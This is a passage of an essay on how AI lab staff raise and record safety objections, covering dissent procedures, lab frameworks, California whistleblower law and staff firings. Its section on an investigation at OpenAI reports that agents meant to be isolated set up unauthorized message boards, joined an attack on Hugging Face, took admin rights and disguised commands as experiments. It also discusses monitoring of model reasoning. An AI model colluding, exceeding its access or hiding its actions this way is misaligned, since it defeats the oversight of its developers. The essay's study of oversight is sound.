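If nobody replies to the evaluator, she can post again or decide that she has done enough. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in various industries for a study published in 2003, and 85% said they had at least once kept an important issue from their boss. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear of a bad reputation, for example as a troublemaker. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and slightly fewer feared punishment.

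Forty interviews are too few to give precise percentages, and none of this took place at an AI lab. But the order of the reasons is interesting, because a promise not to retaliate does little for someone who mainly worries about looking silly or thinks nobody is listening. Connor Leahy, now at ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, described the same fear in September 2026, when he told The New York Times that AI workers had been "very scared" of seeming too alarmist or extreme.

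Some also think that caution hurts their careers. That month the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews in which current and former lab employees said that labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade says the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts and ended up with a disproportionate number from safety teams. It had published 12 of its 22 interviews by the time of SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only one of those 12 people had worked at Anthropic, so the complaint is mostly evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

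The complaint is still plausible. French-Owen writes that OpenAI has mostly promoted leaders for having good ideas and carrying them out, and he calls the Codex launch a highlight of his career. A launch has a date, a team and customers, but if the evaluator's rerun gives a score of 40%, she will have used 32 hours of her colleagues' time to show that the launch was fine. A manager who wants to hear the next concern should thank her by name in the channel where she posted this one and say that the check was worth doing.

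Someone also has to be responsible for answering. French-Owen says that at OpenAI the team that plans to do the work usually makes the decisions about it. This is quick, but it leaves the evaluator waiting for a reply from the people whose launch she wants to delay. Reorganizations make this worse, because the manager who promised to look into her concern may have a different job by the time she follows up. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that the company was becoming more siloed and its direction harder to influence. Some organizations formally require a named person to reply, but elsewhere a memo can go unanswered simply because an executive is busy.

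### The group chat that went public

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, working on the stage of training that gives models their basic knowledge. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

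Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he didn't call it fake, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out. He thought researchers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* also quotes him accusing executives and senior researchers of choosing sensible-sounding words for the press while admitting in private that they were afraid.

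None of this was new to colleagues. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff chat that New York Times reporters saw, and called it a good thing. Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google were having similar conversations in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of the AI safety chats they were in and the open letters they had signed.

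A group chat can show people that others share their worry, but it is a poor place to get an answer. The people who could give one are usually not in it, and members who all agree have no need to spell out what they want. Each of them may also assume that someone else has told management. Reporters got to see this chat, so its members took some of the risk of speaking openly without getting a reply.

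The executives, however, almost certainly knew about the general fear, since Amodei had described his own in a memo four years earlier. The staff chats therefore differ from the evaluator's case, in which the decision-makers lack a fact. In the chats, everyone already held the worrying belief, and it is unclear whether anyone had connected it to a decision. In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates at length, Coxon mentions no memo that a manager ignored and no launch that he tried to stop. He told The New York Times that leaving was "mostly a gradual emotional thing". That feeling is hard to put into a decision memo, and his resignation is weak evidence about how Anthropic handles the memos it gets.

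One of his objections would apply even if the company had a perfect system for answering memos. He wrote that nobody should start such a gamble from a private company's Slack. On this view, outsiders who bear the risk also deserve a say.

The companies responded within days. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On the Saturday after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower progress. Months of private chats had not achieved this, but the public post may not have been the only cause. Alarm had been growing since July, and Amodei may have been working on his essay already. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that by slowing down, the labs meant "don't speed up a lot". Both companies released new models that month, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

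The labs argue that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival, perhaps in China, and that agreeing among themselves to slow down could break competition law. Anthropic has said that it will "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". After Anthropic listed on the stock market, Amodei promised not to speed up training or releases until the company was confident enough in its models' safety. Irving thinks the labs exaggerate the difficulty and that one of them could simply stop. Reasonable people inside the labs disagree about this, and a researcher who loses the argument has still been heard.

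In November, Axios reported a rift between researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than 20 interviews. Several employees felt that their executives were out of touch with the severity of the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Someone whose memo nobody opened might say that, but so might someone who had discussed it with Amodei for an hour and failed to convince him, so the complaint alone doesn't show that a concern went unheard.

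Anthropic encourages staff to challenge leaders openly, including in their notebook channels, on the theory that open disagreement builds trust. The best evidence for this from September is a public reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on aligning AI with human intentions. He said that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for superintelligence. He still had the same job in late November, according to press reports. But Hubinger is senior, and his fears resemble those of his chief executive. A harder test would be a junior employee telling the company, in a channel everyone reads, to postpone a particular model.

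Someone in the staff chat could have set that test by writing to the executives: "Sixty of us want the company to hold off training a larger model until outsiders have checked how the current one behaves when there are no signs that it is being monitored. Will you do this? Please answer by 1 October and give your reasons." The executives might well have said no, but the sixty would have known who had refused and why.

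## Putting the decision and the disagreement on file

Suppose the head of testing answers the evaluator on a call, telling her that the chat product has the same length limit as the test, so users will also see only fragments. The executives approve the launch without a rerun. The lab has heard her concern, but a later reader will know that only if somebody files a record of it.

*Recorded dissent* is a written disagreement that an organization keeps with the decision it opposes, ideally with a written reply.

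### Two files on one launch

In one version of the story, the lab files only the launch memo, with the score of 26%, the danger line of 50%, three names and a date. In the other, the executives attach a note, and the evaluator checks the wording before they sign:

> On 3 March an evaluator asked us to rerun the 90 answers that the test software had cut off. She estimates a true score of about 40%. The head of testing advised against it because the chat product has the same length limit. The evaluator replied that users can get past it by typing "continue", and he accepts that point. We are launching on 24 March without the rerun because we think a score above 50% is unlikely. If anyone gets a complete, dangerous answer from the released model, we will rerun all 90 within two days. The evaluator has read this note and still disagrees.

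A year later, a stranger posts detailed weapons instructions that came from the model, and an investigator opens the file.

| Investigator's question | Launch memo alone | Launch memo with the note |
|---|---|---|
| What did the executives think the score was? | 26% | Perhaps 40%, after a correction |
| Who knew about the cut-off answers? | Apparently nobody | The evaluator, the head of testing and all three executives |
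| Why was there no rerun? | The question doesn't come up | They thought a score above 50% was unlikely |
| What should have made them reconsider? | Unknown | A complete, dangerous answer from the released model |
| Was the true score over the line? | Unknown without a new test | Unknown without a new test |

With only the memo, the investigator would probably blame the evaluator for missing a fault in her own test. The note protects her from that, and it also protects the executives if a rerun gives 40%, since they said they expected that result.

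The note takes perhaps half an hour to write. Getting three executives to sign a sentence about a risk they have chosen to accept is harder, and one who hesitates may decide that 32 hours of testing is better. The evaluator needs to see the wording because a manager in a hurry might write "concerns about grading were discussed and resolved", which would be worse than having no note.

### Who decides at the labs

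Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* name the people who make safety decisions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer about who makes them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment? | Staff experts | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Staff, not further specified |
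| Who reviews it? | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Internal safety and compliance councils |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | The councils approve the response |
| What does the board get? | The decision, the report and the internal feedback | Oversight through its Safety and Security Committee | Not spelled out |
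| Does the lab keep objections? | Yes, as part of the feedback | It keeps the group's reasoning | Not spelled out |

Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. After staff experts draft it, colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence. The report and their feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy of that name. After deciding, they send everything to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

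So if an evaluator wrote in that feedback that the software had cut off 90 answers, she could expect the directors to receive her objection. Of the three procedures, this comes closest to recorded dissent, but Anthropic doesn't promise to answer each comment or to publish the feedback.

The board and the Trust usually learn of the decision after it is made. But they must approve the report if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little risk because competitors have similar ones.

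The evaluator might also find no draft to comment on, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every release. It promises a separate analysis only when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. She could write to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves releases. Anthropic also has a channel for reporting suspected breaches of its own policy, and it promises to investigate and document each report and to update the board every quarter. But her complaint that a test gave the wrong score may not count as a breach.

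Anthropic used to promise the full text of its Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026, it has guaranteed the full text to at least 200 employees, and the rest of those staff get a version with minimal redactions. The guarantee could cover fewer than 4% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company, which is reasonable, but it also counts on these readers to object if the public version leaves out something important.

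OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. A record of a rejected recommendation is especially useful because it shows that the leaders knew of the advice and went against it. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI will document the group's reasoning and let employees ask for a summary. It is less clear what happens to the view of an outvoted member. OpenAI can reopen an assessment when new data arrives, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The evaluator's twenty reruns would seem to qualify.

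For one recent decision, OpenAI made public the date, the rule and the conclusion, but not whether its advisers agreed with one another. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the framework's highest level, and it requires safeguards even during development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the evidence preliminary.

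OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). When rules and teams change this often, a lab should file each decision with a copy of the rules in force at the time, because a later reader may otherwise judge the decision by the wrong version.

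Google's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before the company releases a model with certain dangerous abilities. The February 2025 version names bodies that may approve the company's response to such a model, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. An evaluator at the company could learn from these documents which committee to write to, but not whether the committee would keep a written objection on file.

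### The file on Claude Opus 4.6

In 2025, Anthropic first tried publishing outside criticism beside its own assessment. Its report (Anthropic, 2025) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe by acting against its makers' wishes, and appeared with reviews by METR and Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR found the report's redactions justified on balance. According to Anthropic's alignment blog, the team behind the report largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern, and thought more time could have settled some of the disagreements. Anthropic was right to publish the report and reviews anyway, because a team that waits for consensus may end up negotiating the objections away.

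The file on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, is fuller. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says the company blacked out text that would directly help people misuse the model or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR read the whole report, including five passages missing from the public version. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

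METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version of the report, and METR (2026) covers a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR thought that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, meaning how likely they are to catch a model with bad aims.

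Anthropic's broader Risk Report, also from February, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR considered its sample too small and its answer options too coarse. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It pointed out, too, that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

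Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Recording only METR's agreement would be accurate but would omit the most useful part of the review. METR published its original review alongside a version updated for the corrections it expected from Anthropic, and explained the differences in an appendix. Someone who read only the corrected versions might never learn about the missing answer.

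METR reviewed only some of the risks, and a serious problem lay outside its review. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters were still off when the February report came out. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so finding suspicious exchanges later required going back to the raw transcripts.

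The public knows about this because Anthropic disclosed it in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The policy obliges the company to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the disclosures on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which outsiders can't easily check.

Outside review is also mostly voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires it only if a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and is too heavily redacted for the public to judge its conclusion. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers may receive the report a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive more than five weeks after the chief executive's decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

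### Procedures that oblige managers to answer

Two US government agencies have gone further than the labs and given staff a right to a written reply.

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. An employee who disagrees with a foreign policy can send a message to the Secretary of State. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the Policy Planning Staff normally acknowledges the message within two working days, passes it to senior officials, and sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The manual forbids reprisals. The channel is only for policy questions, so an employee can't use it to complain about a manager.

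In most years, diplomats send only a handful of these messages, but some have attracted many signatures. In 2016, 51 officials urged military strikes against the Syrian government, and in 2017 about 1,000 opposed President Trump's first travel ban. The 2017 message became public almost at once, and the White House press secretary said the signers should "get with the program or they can go", which made the promise of no reprisals less credible.

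The time limit can also be too long. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Kabul fell on 15 August, nine days before even the limit of 30 working days would have run out. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied. When a congressional committee later demanded a copy, the State Department resisted for months, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters. The procedure had created a record, but the public still could not judge whether Blinken's reply was a good one.

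The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, has two procedures for handling employees' objections. An employee who objects to a document still in preparation can formally refuse to agree to it. The employee writes down the reasons, a manager writes a response, and both statements stay with the document. An employee who objects to a position the agency has already adopted can file a *differing professional opinion*. A three-person panel, with one member drawn from a list the employee supplies, studies the objection and reports to a senior manager. The agency aims to decide within 120 days of accepting the case. The employee can appeal, and can ask the agency to publish the file.

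These cases are also rare, typically a few a year, and they can run late. In July 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The agency rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September, and the plant kept running throughout. The Associated Press reported on the dispute in August 2014, before the agency released the file. Anyone can now read Peck's argument and the panel's reply.

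The first of the commission's procedures would suit the evaluator better, because nobody has signed the launch memo yet and a 120-day review would end more than three months after the launch. A lab could copy the first procedure with much shorter limits. A named manager would have to reply in writing within two working days, and nobody could approve the launch until the reply was in the file. To prevent abuse, the lab could let the manager answer a weak objection in one sentence.

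### Six days inside OpenAI

Anthropic decided which documents to show METR, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, outsiders got to examine a lab's raw records. During a hacking test, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages through company software. About 700 joined the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

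OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This was a good check because it didn't depend on OpenAI's word.

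Other things they could not check:

- They could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves either, and had to request data.
- Agents had gained administrator rights over the message board's server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records but could not rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked as experiments.
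- There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze it. The same model had supplied about 5% of the agents. It made errors and sometimes described the agents' misconduct too charitably.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The private version had over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in public. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting choices. A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong refused to call such a report independent, and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

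The narrow scope matters even more for safety concerns. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. Outsiders can read the agents' reasoning in detail, but it would also be valuable to know when staff first noticed the message boards, whether anyone wrote a warning, and who answered it. OpenAI had limited the investigation to seven questions about the models and the test, and excluded its own safeguards and its handling of the incident. OpenAI conceded in its own report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

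Access also depends on staff who are willing to help. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, was one of three safety researchers the company fired in October, for reasons that they dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was making up its rules for the investigation as it went along. They urge it to keep Sam Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was planning a METR review of its own incidents. A lab should agree on the rules for an investigation before an accident, including which staff may talk to the investigators and about what.

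METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These logs would be more useful if they included the warnings that came before each incident.

### What regulators and auditors will ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it promise to give the EU's AI Office two main documents: a framework for managing severe risks and a report on each model, normally due by the time of release. In the report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what conditions would change that, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders had a say. It must also include results from independent evaluators or explain why there are none.

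The evaluator's condition, 48 passes out of 90, would fit well in such a report. But a company could fill in every part of it without mentioning that she disagreed.

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework, and to summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators when they release a new model. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices fit the California law and the European code.

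Outside audits are newer. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This implements a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so it is not yet clear which documents the auditors will see. From 2028, Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers.

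Anthropic already promises an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its own procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the internal feedback on a Risk Report reached the board, but would not have to check whether the 26% was right.

An auditor who starts from the decision file will find only the objections recorded in it. The check METR used at OpenAI would work here too. The auditor could draw 100 comments at random from the channels where staff discuss test results, pick out those that question a result, and look for each one in the file for that launch. If the lab had filed only the launch memo, the evaluator's post would appear in the sample but not in the file.

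## Taking a concern to the board or outside the company

The executives have approved the launch without the rerun, and the evaluator still disagrees after reading their reasons. She can let the decision stand, or take her memo to someone who could overrule the executives or embarrass them into changing their minds. The table lists her options, starting with the one closest to her manager.

| Route | What the document can contain | What protects the author |
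|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | Everything, including the model's dangerous answers | Company policy, and California law if a member has power to investigate |
| Board | Everything, though directors may need help with the technical parts | Company policy, and a legal channel that reaches directors every quarter |
| Regulator | Evidence of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | California law, at its strongest |
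| Outside evaluator | Whatever the lab's sharing rules allow | Mostly those same rules |
| Public | Nothing confidential | Many co-signers, or having already resigned |

A safety committee is the easiest place for an employee to take a concern. At OpenAI, she would write to the Safety Advisory Group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the group had recently taken over all of the company's safety governance. Its leaders rotate after a year, so a new chair may not know what the last one promised her. Its members are also company leaders, and she would be asking them to overrule their colleagues.

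### What California law protects

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has been in force since January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a large developer must run an internal channel through which certain employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused of wrongdoing in the report.

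The evaluator's launch is three weeks away. The first monthly update could arrive after the model is public, and the directors might not hear about the concern for another two months. Her colleagues would also guess who wrote an anonymous report. The channel is better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as a lab weakening its tests a little with each new model.

SB 53 forbids retaliation only for some reports by some people, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. "Covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger, even if nobody has broken a law. An evaluator is almost certainly covered, but an engineer on the chat product may not be. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could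 kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

Expert help with a biological weapon is one of the risks the law lists. But the evaluator thinks there is only a 5% chance that the true score is over the lab's danger line, and even then several other things would have to happen before 50 people died. It is unclear whether a court would call that danger specific and substantial. The institute also found that an employee may use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that the danger exists, but is protected from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause" to believe it. Someone with an honest worry but thin evidence could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this part of the law if the company punished her.

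She would have a stronger case if the lab published the 26% score. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and any employee may report a suspected breach to the authorities. She would only have to show that the executives knew about the cut-off answers and published the score without mentioning them, not estimate anyone's chance of dying. The note they signed for the decision file would show this.

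If the lab fired her and she sued, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then need "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. She could also ask for a temporary court order, and the judge would have to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. These provisions are strong, but the state's fine for retaliation is weak, because its maximum of $10,000 per violation is tiny for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

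The retaliation rule covers reports to California's Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't cover reports to a journalist or a friend at METR. The rule also doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, even though labs often hire contractors to test models.

A regulator may also be slow to understand a report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* says the Attorney General's office would have to work out what a claim about bioweapons means, test it, and decide what to do. The office was hiring an AI expert to help. The expert might agree with the evaluator, but the institute notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. If the evaluator wants 90 answers rerun before 24 March, a sympathetic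 director would probably help her more.

### Fifty-two pages for three directors

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, wrote a 52-page memo about Sam Altman, the chief executive. He described it in a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

Sutskever had been talking to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

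He sent the memo to those three directors as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear. He also sent the board a similar memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

The secrecy was meant to protect a narrow majority. On the six-member board, Sutskever and the three independent directors outnumbered Altman and Brockman four to two. If Altman had read the memo in advance and won over one of the four, the vote would have been tied. The four dismissed him on 17 November.

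Five days later Altman was on his way back. OpenAI's executives had told the board that the company would be destroyed unless he returned, and Toner had replied that allowing its destruction could be consistent with its mission. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that even Sutskever came to support his return.

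The memo had reached all four directors whose votes were needed, but they then had to persuade several hundred employees who had never seen it. The board's public statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees had to weigh that phrase against what they knew of him as chief executive, and many also owned equity that would be worth far less if the company collapsed. The directors could hardly share the screenshots, since that would have exposed Murati as well as Sutskever.

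Publishing the memo might not have saved them, because hardly anyone had checked it. The part closest to a safety concern was about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that November. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about putting the model through a safety review, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. When a lawyer asked him in 2025 whether the model had gone through the review, he didn't know. Another passage explained why Altman had left an earlier job. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from a third executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it.

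The accusations may still have been true, but Kwon and Lightcap could perhaps have confirmed or corrected them in a few minutes. A director who repeated them in public would have risked a flat denial. Sutskever said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". He also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

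The directors could have kept the memo secret and still tested its claims by having an outside lawyer interview a few witnesses before the vote. They could also have drafted the two pages they would give the staff the next morning. If they couldn't write them without exposing Murati, they would have found that out before removing Altman.

An investigation followed, and in March 2024 it found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board. According to a Washington Post report that Transformer cites, the investigators offered employees no way to share information confidentially. They therefore had no safe way to add firsthand accounts, which the memo lacked most.

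### Aschenbrenner's two documents

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people, told Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo saying OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. He said a few colleagues and leaders found it helpful. After a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of directors, though none had asked him for evidence, and they pressed management about it.

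*OpenAI #8* quotes him on what happened next: "I got an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board." According to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, he says HR also told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. If his account is right, the memo led directors to question management, but their questions also revealed that somebody had written to them. An author who goes to the board should ask the director to raise the subject without mentioning a memo, though in a small team the executives may still guess.

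OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that it had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, and that it wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to human-level AI. He said he had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive, and that this was normal at the company. When he asked which part was confidential, he said, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he was told that the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned again.

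OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It disagreed with his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined.

The planning document is the more useful case for other authors. Nonprofit researchers often share drafts like this, and an outside reader is often the most likely to spot a mistake. Aschenbrenner decided for himself what to remove, and OpenAI made its own judgment months later. If he had asked someone to approve the outside version and kept the reply, he and OpenAI would have had much less to argue about.

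### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

They had also been arguing about chains of thought, the notes in which many models work through a problem before answering. Researchers read these notes to catch misbehavior, but some new designs would let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. In August, Balesni and colleagues drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He shared it inside the company and discussed it with a director and a senior executive.

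On 1 September, The Information published a story saying that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes OpenAI's search for the leaker. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some of them had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app, to disappear. A week later the company called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Balesni says the investigators suspected that the leak came through Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

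OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a public note on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also alleged "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings, and said they generally keep employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

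The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies and in posts and interviews. The table lists their replies beside OpenAI's statements on each point.

| Point in dispute | The researchers' reply | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| The story in The Information | None of them was the source, and the story damaged their own work | The note of 9 October doesn't mention it |
| Korbak's contact with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
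| Balesni's contact with Greenblatt | He had permission to talk to him and removed company secrets from the proposal | No specific answer |
| Disappearing messages | Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this wasn't the only reason |
| An executive's email, which Wang could open | She had access for recruiting, had asked to lose it, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | The access itself was not a problem |

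Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only verbally. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't settle this from the public record, because a company would say very little whether it had a weak case or was protecting its secrets and its former employees' privacy.

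Korbak and colleagues also mention a rumour, "allegations about a shared board-level memo", which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them. They think it rests on a mistaken assumption. They don't describe the memo, so readers can't tell who wrote it, who is supposed to have shared it, or with whom. An employee thinking of writing to the board may gather that something about such memos is dangerous without learning what to avoid.

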